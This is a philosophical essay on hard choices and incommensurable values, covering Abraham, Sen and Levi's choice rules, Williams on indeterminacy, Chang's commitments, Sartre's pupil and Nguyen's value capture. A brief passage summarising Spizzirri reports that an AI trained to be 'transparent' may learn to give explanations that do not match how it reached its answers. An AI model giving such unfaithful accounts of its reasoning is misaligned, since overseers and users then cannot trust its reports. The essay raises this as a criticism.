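A past choice might have authority because deciding to obey gives Abraham a reason to carry on. Broome rejects this kind of answer. *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* treats the relevant requirement as a conditional. If the Queen intends to catch a plane at ten and believes that she will do so only if she intends to be awake at six, rationality requires her to intend to be awake at six. She can also satisfy the requirement by giving up the flight, so it doesn't follow that she has a reason to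 get up. According to the *bootstrapping objection*, if intentions created reasons, people could give themselves a reason to do anything, however foolish, just by intending to do it. Smith (2016) thinks philosophers have come to treat this objection as a dogma, and that nobody can properly investigate whether intentions give reasons until philosophers drop it.

Michael Bratman defends the authority of plans on other grounds. People depend on plans to carry out complicated projects and to cooperate, so he thinks they are under rational pressure to stick to a plan unless there is a problem with it. Abraham's plan does not have a problem just because turning back is also permissible. He should therefore decide at home and reopen the question only if something new comes up.

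David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further. They judge a way of deliberating by how well it serves the person's concerns, and they accept that it may require an act that does no good by itself. Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle* illustrates this. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you already have the money or you don't, so drinking gains you nothing. But if you know that you won't drink, you can hardly form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that if you did well to adopt the plan, you should drink. Many philosophers find that absurd and count it against their view. Bratman also asks people to consider whether they will regret keeping to a plan, which seems to let them refuse the toxin.

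Planning helps Abraham most if he does it before he leaves, because once he plans to kill Isaac, any rational pressure to stick to his plans is pressure to go through with the killing.

The remaining possibility is to accept the loss. On this view, Abraham should treat the damaged trust like money already spent and ask only which of his present options are permissible. Both are, so he may turn back. He has wasted a journey and hurt his son, but neither setting out nor turning back was irrational. This seems right for a single choice with a life at stake, but it works badly for a council that lays foundations at the mill site, moves to the station site after an election, and moves back after the next one. Each decision could be defensible, but the town would pay for two sets of foundations to build one clinic.

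### Two rules for a single choice

Amartya Sen's rule for choosing among partly ranked options allows any option that no other option beats. The philosopher Isaac Levi's stricter rule allows an option only if it is best on at least one admissible weighting. The rules agree when there are two options but can disagree when there are three. Suppose the council's admissible weights on doctors run from 0.3 to 0.7, and somebody proposes a market site that has room for six doctors and saves five minutes. On the scales from 0 to 100, it scores 25 for doctors and 50 for the journey.

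| Weight on doctors | Mill site | Station site | Market site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 70 | 42.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 32.5 |

The market site beats the mill site at a weight of 0.3 and the station site at 0.7, so neither of them beats it at every weight. Sen's rule therefore allows the market site, but Levi's rule excludes it because at every weight at least one of the other two sites does better.

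Levi's reasoning is persuasive if the councillors are trying to act on some acceptable view of what matters, since no acceptable view recommends the market site. They might answer that they want a compromise because it would spare them a bad failure on either criterion. The market site does have the highest worst score, 32.5 against 30 for each of the others. Levi also uses a cautious test of roughly this kind, but Williams (2014) explains in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* that Levi applies it only to options that some acceptable view recommends, so the market site has already been ruled out.

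The disagreement disappears if the council is willing to toss a coin between the mill and the station and to judge the toss by its average score. That average is 50 whatever the weights, so the toss always beats the market site, and Sen's rule then excludes the market site too. Councillors who still prefer it must value something that the two criteria leave out, and they could add that to the model.

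Levi also thinks that the conflict remains after a choice is made. A council that picks the mill site because it has run out of time has not learned that doctors deserve more weight. It may choose among the options that pass his test by secondary values, such as which site is cheaper to maintain, but doing so does not settle the weights.

### A dollar in one of two boxes

Unranked options cause a different problem when the chooser does not know which of them she will get. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, devised a puzzle about two closed boxes. Suppose Rosa cannot rank a ski holiday against a beach holiday, and a dollar more or less would not change that. A fair coin toss determines which holiday voucher goes into which box, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box.

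| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Ski holiday and $1 | Beach holiday and $1 |
| Right box | Beach holiday | Ski holiday |

It seems obvious that she should take the left box, because each box gives her an even chance of each holiday and the left one adds a dollar. This is an instance of *stochastic dominance*, the principle that a person should prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of outcomes they like better.

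But if the coin landed heads, Rosa is choosing between the beach and skiing with a dollar, and she has no preference. If it landed tails, she is choosing between skiing and the beach with a dollar, and again she has no preference. She knows in advance that, whichever box she takes, she will not like its contents less than those of the other. According to a principle called *statewise maximality*, this is enough to make either box permissible.

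The range of weights supports taking the dollar. Suppose skiing is worth 100 and the beach 60 on one admissible weighting, the values are reversed on another, and a dollar is worth 1 on both. On the first weighting, the left box is better by 41 if the coin landed heads and worse by 39 if it landed tails, so it is better by 1 on average. On the second, the results for heads and tails are reversed and the average is the same. The left box therefore has the higher expected value on each way of completing Rosa's preferences, so Levi's rule requires it. Repeated play also favors the left box, because over a hundred plays she could expect about fifty of each holiday whether she always chose left or always chose right, but always choosing left would bring an extra $100.

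Defenders of statewise maximality can reply that Rosa has no weighting, so she has nothing to average. They think a theory goes wrong if it forbids an option whose result is certain not to be worse. Their opponents have to explain why Rosa must prefer a box when she would lose that preference as soon as she learned how the coin had landed, whichever way it landed. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* rejects that argument from full information and defends taking the dollar. It argues partly that reasoning from chances is appropriate at least where nothing is incomparable, and it uses other standard principles to extend the verdict to boxes like Rosa's. Doody argues in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that no decision theory for incomplete preferences can satisfy all of a handful of constraints that are each plausible. The case for the dollar seems to me better whenever a person's values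 do limit the weights, but it requires giving up something that many people find attractive.

### Making up one's mind

J. Robert G. Williams has developed a theory for choices in which the facts run out. In his 2014 paper, Alpha is about to enter a machine that will alter body and mind so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, is still Alpha. If Alpha invests $100 now, Omega will get thousands. Alpha cares only about Alpha, and Williams assigns these values:

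| | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

Alpha already knows all the facts, so there is no probability of survival to calculate with. If there were an even chance of surviving, investing would average 0 and refusing −40, so Alpha should invest. Williams says Alpha may do whatever is best on some acceptable way of settling the question. Alpha may therefore invest or refuse, but should not hedge. If investing half the money gave results halfway between, it would score 55 and −95, which is not best in either column. Tossing a coin between investing and refusing has the same averages. Williams therefore distinguishes tossing a coin from choosing at random, where Alpha picks investing or refusing without being disposed beforehand towards either.

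His later survey of the subject, *Indeterminate Oughts*, compares three ways of advising people when it is indeterminate what they ought to do:

- **Treat it as ordinary uncertainty.** On Williamson's account of vagueness, nobody can find the boundaries of vague words because small changes in how people speak would move them. Williams doubts that this works for "permissible". Two communities that applied the word differently would seem to disagree about ethics, rather than to be talking about different things.
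- **Change the logic.** Perhaps "you ought to give to the arts charity" is neither true nor false, or is both, or is true to some degree. Suppose you have promised to bring something blue, and you can bring a blue spoon or a fork on the border between blue and green. You should surely bring the spoon, but the most usable versions of the first two proposals struggle to explain why. If permissibility comes in degrees, you can choose the most permissible option.
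- **Make up your mind.** An option is acceptable as long as it is not determinately wrong.

Williams defends making up one's mind, which he says involves more than picking. One example is the person who may or may not have promised to vote for Mary. By voting for her, the person resolves to treat such words as a promise in future and comes to believe that they are one. The choice is defensible because nobody can condemn it without taking a side on the same unsettled question.

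This account also explains why such choices leave people uneasy. The voter now believes that voting for Mary was right, but knows that the same process could just as easily have led to the opposite vote and the opposite belief. An unreliable way of deciding can produce the right act, but a conscientious person will not be comfortable relying on it. Williams concludes that people should choose something determinately permissible when they can. This is why the spoon is the better choice, although choosing the fork would not be determinately wrong.

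Chang objects that hard choices leave a perplexity that borderline cases of "bald" do not. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, uses this explanation to reply that little depends on who is bald. In one of his cases, Alpha must decide whether Omega or a stranger, Beta, will do forced labour, which would be twice as hard and twice as long for Omega. It is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. If he is, Omega should do the labour, since Alpha is being paid for it. If not, Beta should, because Beta would suffer less. The choice involves no conflict between values such as art and security, but it is just as troubling. This is good evidence that indeterminacy can produce the perplexity, though it doesn't show that indeterminacy always does.

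The hardest part of the theory to accept is that a voter who knows that no fact makes the words a promise is supposed to end up judging that they were one. Williams's 2014 paper also describes a more modest version, in which people remain uncertain and merely keep track of their choices to prevent them from clashing. That version is closer to Levi's view, and it does not require anyone to believe something because they had to act.

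### Creating a reason by committing

Chang thinks that when the reasons a situation provides leave two options on a par, a person can commit to one of them and thereby gain a new reason to choose it. For example, someone torn between law and the clarinet can commit to music. She then has most reason to pursue music, although she did not have most reason to pursue either option before. On Williams's account, she would instead judge that art deserves more weight, and that judgment would not create a new reason.

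The bootstrapping objection applies less easily to Chang's view than to the claim that every intention creates a reason. She holds that commitment can create a reason only when the other reasons don't settle the choice, so nobody can acquire a reason to do something plainly foolish or cruel by willing it. But if Abraham's options are on a par, committing himself to God would give him a further reason to kill Isaac.

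That suggests a limit to the idea. A would-be clarinettist who commits to music bears most of the burden herself, and the choice helps determine what kind of life she has, whereas the burden of Abraham's commitment falls on Isaac. Similarly, a transplant board cannot justify a patient's lower place on the list by saying it has committed itself to efficiency. The patient would want a reason that existed before the commitment.

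In both accounts, what a person may choose depends on their past choices. Williams reports Chang's argument that permission to choose either of two options must depend on a person's other choices, since otherwise people could make a series of trades that left them with something worse. In the weighted model, each choice narrows the range of weights. If Abraham sets out, he rules out weights on obedience below 0.5, and turning back would require one of those weights.

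### Looking for a better option

All of these rules take the options as given. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, ask when it is worth examining the options more closely. In their main example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and quarrel over how to divide it. On reflection, the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything they care about.

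Their central theorem concerns a person who splits an option into two more specific versions, with values u₁ and u₂. Let q be the probability of the first version if the person had chosen without distinguishing them. Then, on average,

**max(u₁, u₂) > q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂**

Suppose an option seems to be worth 50, but reflection reveals two versions that were equally likely, one worth 40 and the other worth 60. The person can now choose the one worth 60. The result holds only if people do not expect reflection to raise or lower the option's average value, think the versions might differ, and can reflect without any downside. If reflection has a downside, they should continue only while the expected gain from another round is at least as large as that downside.

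The same process can end a conflict without settling the weights. If the clinic's architect finds that a second storey would give the station site room for nine doctors, that site would match the mill site on doctors and save six more minutes, so it would be the better choice whatever the weights. Even somebody who thinks it wrong to trade one value against the other could accept this. Kerala did something similar when it arranged schooling so that poor families did not have to give up their children's work.

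London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some chance of revealing such an option, but only if the person's expectations already allow for one. They don't establish how large the chance is. Abraham might look for a form of obedience that spares Isaac, but if God's command is as specific as it sounds, there is none. Their result is a good reason to look again before making a painful choice, but it doesn't settle what to do if the search fails.

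### Can an AI agent recognise a hard choice?

Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current AI agents cannot recognise unranked options, because their designers build them to optimise. One common design adds up weighted scores, which ranks every pair, as the council's formula did. Another lists every option that no other option matches or beats on all objectives. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on that list, since the cake is better for pleasure, but nobody finds that choice hard. The list also does not distinguish unranked options from equally good ones.

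Wang suggests, but has not tested, giving an agent several scoring models with slightly different weights. If the same option scores highest in every model, the agent prefers it. Otherwise, it treats the choice as hard. This is the method of admissible weights in another form, so it has the same limits. Someone still has to choose the range of weights, and when the models give different results, this could be either because no single set of weights is right or because the designers do not know which set is.

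An agent that recognises a hard choice may still be unable to resolve it. Wang thinks people often resolve hard choices by rethinking their priorities until they prefer one option, and that no known technology lets an agent revise its objectives as independently. An agent could pick at random or pass the choice to a person. Chang favours keeping a person involved, but a self-driving car in traffic may not have time to consult one. Wang leaves open whether anyone should build agents that resolve hard choices for themselves, because such agents might revise their priorities in ways their users would reject.

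Wang excludes language models on the grounds that they play the role of a decision-maker and do not weigh real objectives. Even if that is right, it matters less to people who let such a model act for them. They live with the result either way, and they have the same interest in knowing whether their values settled the choice.

### After the choice

Suppose the council's admissible weights fall on both sides of the tipping point and it chooses the mill site. A year later it must place a dental clinic, with the same trade-off between staff and journeys. If the council made up its mind in Williams's sense, it judged that extra staff matter more than shorter journeys, and it should apply that judgement again. On Levi's view it made no such judgement and may favour shorter journeys this time, provided the two decisions together are not worse at every weight than another pair it could have made.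 Some residents could argue that fairness means treating like cases alike, and others that it means giving those who lost last time their turn.

These views differ less on how open the council should be about its choice. On all of them, it misleads people if it reports that a weight of 0.65 proved the mill site better. Levi would have it say that its values allowed either site. On Williams's account, it can sincerely say that it judges doctors more important, if it admits that the same deliberation could have led to the opposite judgment. If Chang is right, the council should say what it has committed itself to, so that residents can object to the commitment as well as to the site.

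The views also differ on when to reconsider. On Levi's view, the council has kept the question open and can return to it whenever doing so takes little effort. Bratman would want the council to have a problem with the plan before reconsidering, such as new figures or a consequence nobody foresaw. On Chang's view, the council would also have to take account of the reason its commitment created.

Sen's and Levi's rules let Abraham turn back at the foot of the mountain without any new argument. But if his earlier decision has its own authority, as a plan, a judgement or a commitment, he needs a further reason to spare his son. This is a reason to give such decisions less authority when they would harm someone who, like Isaac, took no part in making them.

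## Sartre's pupil and the objection that no method can decide

In a Paris lecture in October 1945, which became *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre argued that even a direct order did not settle what Abraham should do, because Abraham still had to decide for himself whether the voice he heard was an angel's. Sartre also described a pupil who had come to him for advice during the German occupation.

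The young man's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him. His father was quarrelling with his mother and inclined to collaborate. His mother lived alone with the young man, and he was her only consolation. He could try to reach England and join the Free French, who were still fighting Germany, or he could stay and help her to live. He was sure to do her some good by staying, but if he left, he might wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp or end up filling in forms in an office, while his absence or death plunged her into despair.

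Sartre argued that no general ethics could settle what his pupil should do. Christian doctrine requires people to love their neighbour and take the harder road, but it does not specify whether the pupil's mother or his compatriots have the greater claim, or which road is harder. Kant's ethics requires treating people as ends and never merely as means. If the pupil stayed, he would risk treating those who fought on his behalf as means, and if he went, he would risk treating his mother as one. He proposed to follow whichever feeling was stronger. Sartre thought this circular, because the only proof that the pupil loved his mother enough to stay would be that he had stayed. Even asking a priest for advice meant choosing which priest to ask, since some were in the resistance and others collaborated. Sartre's own advice was "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

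Sartre did not test these moralities closely. A Kantian can answer that nobody uses soldiers as means by failing to join them, and that the pupil may pursue either aim. A utilitarian has a method for choosing. Suppose staying would certainly do an amount of good m, and going has a probability p of doing a larger amount f. Going is better if p × f is greater than m, so with one chance in ten of reaching a fighting unit, his contribution there would have to do more than ten times as much good as staying. This calculation helps him choose only if he accepts that the two kinds of good should be measured on the same scale, and his loyalty to his mother may be a reason to reject that.

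Sartre also overstates the circularity. The pupil had lived with his mother for years, and his past conduct was some evidence of how much he loved her, though it might not have shown whether he loved her enough to stay with her.

### Claims that nobody chose

The philosopher Charles Taylor thought the example proved the opposite of what Sartre intended. Taylor (1976), in *Responsibility for Self*, takes Sartre to hold that people's values ultimately rest on a *radical choice*, one made without reasons. If that were so, the pupil could end his dilemma at any moment by declaring that one of the claims no longer applied. He could also make buying an ice cream a grievous dilemma, and then decide that it wasn't one. Taylor argues that he can do neither, because his mother's need and his country's defeat make claims on him before he chooses anything.

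Taylor adds a case with no dilemma, in which a man must choose between staying with his ailing mother and taking a holiday on the Riviera. He ought to stay, and it is hard to see how his choice could have made this true. If he already felt obliged to stay, his choice did not create the obligation. If he felt drawn to neither option, Taylor doubts that he made a choice at all.

This is a convincing argument against the view that people create all their values by choosing. It doesn't show that anything ranks the pupil's two claims, and Taylor accepts that the pupil may just have to pick one. A defender of Sartre could accept both points. Sartre says in the lecture that people always choose within a situation they cannot avoid, and he compares a moral choice to making a work of art, which follows no rule set in advance but is not a whim. On this reading, the pupil's choice creates the priority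 of his mother's need but not the need itself. That is close to Chang's view that a commitment can supply a reason when the other reasons don't settle the choice.

### Four things to settle outside the calculation

Someone who offered the pupil a weighted sum would have to do most of the work before adding anything up. The general objection to formal models consists of four claims about that work and its effects:

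1. No calculation determines what counts as a value or whose interests matter. The pupil must already have decided whether revenge is a value at all, and whether a dead brother can have a claim on him.
2. No calculation supplies its own weights. He needs to know how much his mother's happiness counts against a small contribution to freeing France.
3. The scores depend on a description of the situation, which has to come from somewhere else. Going could be "joining the fight" or "filling in forms", and staying could be devotion or an excuse.
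4. Using a model can change what people care about, so that they end up pursuing whatever it measures.

The best case for the claim about description comes from David Wiggins, whose *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1980) distinguishes two relations that an action can have to an end. In the first, the action is a means to the end, as putting on a cloak is a means of keeping warm or taking a drug is a means of relieving pain, and the end is clear before anyone looks for the means. In the second, the action is part of what achieving the end consists in. Someone who wants a satisfying profession has to work out what would count as one, and on Wiggins's reading of Aristotle, this is an intellectual problem that calls for practical wisdom. A weighted sum works well when the ends are already clear. But the pupil wants to be a good son and a good Frenchman, and he can't score his options until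 he knows what being each would require of him in an occupied country.

Analysts can reply that they could score the options under several descriptions and see whether the result changes. That is sensible, but it tests only the descriptions somebody has thought of. According to America's *A Social Imagination*, Taylor later argued that nobody can codify ethics, partly because situations are "unforeseably various". Before 1940, a Frenchman could promise to serve his country without asking which France he meant. After the defeat, both the Vichy government and the Free French claimed to be France, and a 1939 score for "patriotism" would not have distinguished between them.

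The four difficulties can also make one another worse. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues this about AI systems that developers train towards a fixed statement of human values. Developers can try to learn the missing weights from people's choices, but the same choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding. They can keep several objectives separate, but the system still needs an implicit weighting, an arbitrary pick or a human judgement when it acts. The words for the objectives may also stop fitting. A system trained to be "transparent" by giving clear explanations may learn to give ones that do not match how it reached its answer. Spizzirri admits that this does not prove that every fixed specification must fail. He is criticising specifications that have stopped changing in response to what they govern, so his argument has less force against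 a model that its users keep revising.

### Consistency and impossibility

Models are good at exposing inconsistent commitments, which sometimes helps in deciding who counts. A donor who believes that pain matters equally whoever feels it, but leaves hens out of her calculation, has to change either the belief or the calculation. But if she believes that only people matter, she has not contradicted herself, and no test of consistency will change her mind. The pupil's problem is like this second case, because he could put his mother first or France first without contradicting anything else he believes.

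Defenders of models also say that impossibility theorems are answers in their own right. If someone wants a rule that meets certain conditions, a proof that none exists lets them stop looking. Arrow's theorem did this for anyone hoping to combine mere rankings, and Flanigan and Si did it for anyone hoping to uncover every moral priority by asking about pairs of patients. But these results leave open which condition to give up, and that is often a judgement about values. They also don't apply to every hard choice. Arrow's theorem requires at least three options, and the pupil has two. With two options and two loyalties, a rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions by declaring a tie whenever the loyalties disagree, but a tie doesn't help him choose.

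### Stated weights and hidden ones

Sen thinks the lack of a common unit need not cause trouble. In a passage Boot quotes, Sen writes that there may be no problem in deciding what to do "when our priorities or weights over these values are clear enough". Boot replies that the problem is finding the right weights, and this is plainly true for the pupil.

A better argument for models is that hidden weights are worse than stated ones. In the EPA's summary table for the turbine rule, the missing health effects counted as zero, and few readers would notice. By contrast, patients could criticise the lung score because the OPTN had published it. An institution that applies the same rule to thousands of people owes them a statement of that rule, even if it can't prove that the weights are right.

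The argument assumes that there is a weight to hide. A formula usually has one, but the pupil is making a single choice, perhaps the only one of its kind in his life, and he may have no weight to disclose.

Some defenders of models deny this, arguing that every choice reveals a trade-off, so if he stays, he has shown what his mother is worth to him. But even in the clinic example, a single choice shows at most a limit on one side of the exchange rate. Suppose the council picks the mill site, which has four more doctors, over the station site, which saves six more minutes. If the councillors have an exchange rate, and if they considered only doctors and minutes, then a doctor is worth at least a minute and a half to them. It could be worth two minutes or two hundred. If they later pass up one extra doctor to save five minutes, the rate must lie between a minute and a half and five minutes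 per doctor.

The choice also doesn't show that an exchange rate exists. Suppose the councillors couldn't decide and tossed a coin, which came up for the mill. The next week they tossed it again to choose between one extra doctor and one extra minute, and it came up for the minute. An observer would infer from the first choice that a doctor is worth at least a minute and a half, and from the second that a doctor is worth at most one minute. No exchange rate fits both choices. Even a consistent record of choices can mislead. The German court would forbid shooting down the plane however many people were on the ground, so its refusal is not evidence of a high but finite exchange rate.

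*Beyond Rationalism* describes an argument, which Raz rejects, that people who act for reasons must have found one option better. If options could be incommensurable, the argument goes, people could say only that they saw no reason to prefer A to B and did A, and their own actions would be unintelligible to them. Raz answers that a reason can make an option worth choosing without making it better than the alternative. The pupil can explain why he stayed by saying that his mother needed him, although he could have given an equally good explanation for leaving.

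Even when a choice reveals a weight, it does so too late to guide that choice. This part of Sartre's charge of circularity still stands. An economist who sees the pupil stay with his mother may learn something about how much he loves her, but the pupil needed to know that before he decided.

### When the score takes over

C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) gives the most developed account of how measurement changes what people care about. Value capture happens when people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming meet a simplified version of those values, often a number, and let it dominate their reasoning without adapting it to themselves. They may do so willingly. Nguyen describes how two friends of a relative counted their steps throughout a European holiday. They turned down the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily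 targets. Nguyen objects that people do better with values they have adjusted in light of their own experience. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He began to enjoy climbing once he looked for elegant routes and tried to climb them gracefully.

His main evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, some specialised in academic research, some in corporate law and some in serving poor communities. Applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards most applicants tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could, and most schools gave up their distinctive missions to protect their rank. Nguyen thinks the schools were responding to incentives, while many of the applicants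 seemed to care about the ranking itself. The two motives are hard to tell apart from the outside, because employers look at rankings too, so an applicant who wants a good job has every reason to consider them.

The Human Development Index may be a cleaner case. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that UNDP published it with strong warnings about how much it simplified, but readers mostly ignored them. She also found that governments became very keen to climb the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it. They may have wanted prestige, which is also an incentive. But a government that raises its index for prestige is still guided by UNDP's exchange rates, including the 51 cents for a year of life.

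Nguyen's newest book, *The Score*, came out in January 2026 and begins with his own career. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, nobody told him to care about journal rankings, but everyone around him talked in those terms. He came to assume that success in philosophy meant climbing the rankings, and he grew so bored with his work that he nearly left the profession. He recovered by ignoring the rankings and following his curiosity. The book also distinguishes a goal from a purpose. In a passage quoted in Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026), Nguyen explains that the goal of fly-fishing is to catch fish, but the purpose is something larger. Trying to catch fish makes him look closely at the river and notice when the mayflies hatch and the wild asparagus comes up.

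Nguyen accepts that people need simple targets such as scores, and his criticism does not apply to people who keep them under control. Someone who wants to feel better can count steps for a few months, ask whether it has worked, and change the target if it has not. The danger is that people forget to ask. Nguyen has heard many say that they began with health in mind and noticed years later that their only remaining goal was the step count.

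Taylor points out that putting a value into words also alters it, so avoiding numbers would not keep people's values unchanged. Suppose a man trying to stop overeating sees the struggle as a matter of dignity, until someone persuades him that it is only about getting more satisfaction overall. He still wants to stop eating cream cakes, but for a different reason, and the struggle feels different. Unlike a verbal description, an official metric is hard for one person to rework, because its usefulness depends on everyone applying the same version.

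This limits the argument that stated weights are better than hidden ones. Donated lungs must be allocated under some common rule, so stating the weights takes nothing away from patients. Law school applicants did not need a common rule, because each could have chosen on different grounds. Publishing one set of weights for all of them replaced many private judgements with a single public one, which was a doubtful improvement.

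### What he would still owe

Suppose the pupil finds a good reason to go, and he is right. His mother has still lost her son, and he seems to owe her something. In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams (not the J. Robert G. Williams who wrote about Alpha and Omega) compared conflicts between obligations with conflicts between beliefs. Someone who decides that one of two conflicting beliefs is false has no reason to hold on to any part of it. But deciding to act on one of two conflicting obligations does not show that the other was a mistake. The other can survive as a moral remainder, in the form of regret or a duty to make amends.

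Accepting that both obligations are real seems to lead to a contradiction:

- The pupil ought to stay.
- He ought to go.
- If he ought to do each of two things, he ought to do both.
- If he ought to do something, he can do it.
- He cannot both stay and go.

Bernard Williams gave up the third statement. Others give up one of the first two, saying that the pupil really ought to meet only the stronger obligation. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that such conflicts do not show that a person's principles are inconsistent. She imagined a game in which two players each turn over a card, black beats red, and high beats low. The rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two, but in some deals no conflict arises and the players can follow both rules throughout. Moral principles are consistent in the same sense if people could obey all of them in some possible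 circumstances. Marcus concluded that people have a further duty to arrange their lives and institutions so that conflicts are rarer. Nussbaum draws a similar lesson from her tragic question.

Critics such as Terrance McConnell reply that regret does not prove a real conflict of obligations. A careful driver who kills a child who runs into the road has done nothing wrong, but will feel terrible, and people would think less of a driver who did not. The pupil could likewise feel miserable without having done anything wrong. Anyone who claims that the pupil would feel guilt and not just regret, and that the guilt would be appropriate, must first show that he did something wrong, which is the point in dispute.

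This is a sound objection to any argument that relies only on feelings. A better argument starts from what people have to do afterwards. If you miss lunch with a friend because you are taking an injured stranger to hospital, you have acted rightly, but you owe your friend an explanation and perhaps another lunch, because the stranger's need overrode your friend's claim without removing it. If your friend had cancelled beforehand, there would have been no claim to override and you would owe nothing. The example shows that there can be a remainder without a dilemma or any wrongdoing. It does not show that anyone ever faces two obligations of which neither gives way, because helping the stranger was clearly right.

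An overall score cannot record whether a choice leaves the chooser owing something to someone. Suppose the pupil somehow gives staying 62 points and going 59. A shopper could give two heaters the same scores and owe nobody anything after choosing one. Subtracting points for what the pupil would still owe does not help. If he would owe equally much either way, taking five points from each option leaves the gap at three. If he subtracts points only from going, because of what he would owe his mother, he has probably counted her loss twice, since it already lowered that score.

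Flanigan and Si's model does a little better, because it registers when the losing side was strong. But strong reasons on the losing side don't always create an obligation, since someone with strong reasons for each of two holidays owes nobody anything after choosing one. To record a remainder, the pupil would need a separate list of who had a claim, what it was, and what he should do about it if he chose against them. If he left, he might have to find someone to look after his mother and send her news whenever he could. Public bodies can make such a list too. Boot thinks that open democratic debate can make a decision between incommensurable values legitimate, but that it will sometimes leave what he calls an "ethical deficit".

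### Revising the ends

Henry Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, offers an alternative to weighing. Drawing on Aristotle and Kant, he argues that people can reason about their ultimate ends as well as about the means to them. They do this by *specifying* an end, which means making it more concrete before they act on it. To avoid doing so arbitrarily, they should use a trained perception of the situation to choose the version that fits best with all their other ends. Richardson also holds that the principles people start from need not be absolute, so they can qualify a principle without abandoning it.

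Asking what his ends require could help the pupil more than any set of weights. "Help my mother to live" might mean making sure that she has company, enough to eat and a reason to hope, which may not require living in her house. He might also be able to "fight for France" without wearing a uniform in England. In Taylor's retelling the young man wants to join the Resistance, a small change that suggests an option Sartre does not mention. A Resistance group near home might let him fight and still see his mother, although it could put her in danger too. London and Mohseni recommend looking more closely at the options, but the pupil might not think of this one until he had asked what his ends require.

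The method can make a conflict between values too easy to resolve. If "being a good son" came to mean writing home once a month, it would be compatible with almost any choice, and a young man longing for adventure might persuade himself that this was all it had ever meant. Taylor warns that people's deepest evaluations are the least clear to them and the most open to self-deception, but he still thinks that some ways of expressing them are truer than others. In a passage quoted in Middelkoop's *A Phenomenological Defence of Radical Re-evaluation* (2020), he says that people who question their most basic values rely on their "deepest unstructured sense of what is important" instead of a yardstick. Middelkoop objects that Taylor never establishes that there is no yardstick valid for everyone.

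A harder problem is that more than one set of ends may fit together. The pupil could build his life around his mother and help the cause in some modest way from home. Or he could build it around France and regard the fight as a defence of the country she has to live in. Both lives are coherent. To say that one fits better, he would have to judge how much each revision gives up, which is the comparison he was trying to avoid. On Aristotle's behalf, Anthony Crifasi (1998) proposes in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?* that a single highest end could remove radical incommensurability without being the kind of universal rule that Wiggins rejects. But Crifasi accepts that how anyone could pursue this end would still depend on particular circumstances, so the pupil would have to judge whether it required him to stay or to go.

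Boot doubts that fitting values together is always an improvement. The painter Gauguin left his family and a career in banking to develop his art in Tahiti. If he had lived a more balanced life, he might have been a tolerable husband and a minor painter. Boot cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks balance is only one value among others and people often admire saints for their extravagance. Sartre's pupil might have failed both his mother and France if he had done a little for each.

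The pupil also cannot revise every end on his own. He can reconsider what he wants from his own life, but his mother's claim on him depends partly on what she needs and wants, and Sartre does not report that anyone asked her. If she told him to go, she would release him from part of that claim, and he would owe her less than if he had overridden it. He could still go if she begged him to stay, but he could not justify leaving by redefining what a good son is.
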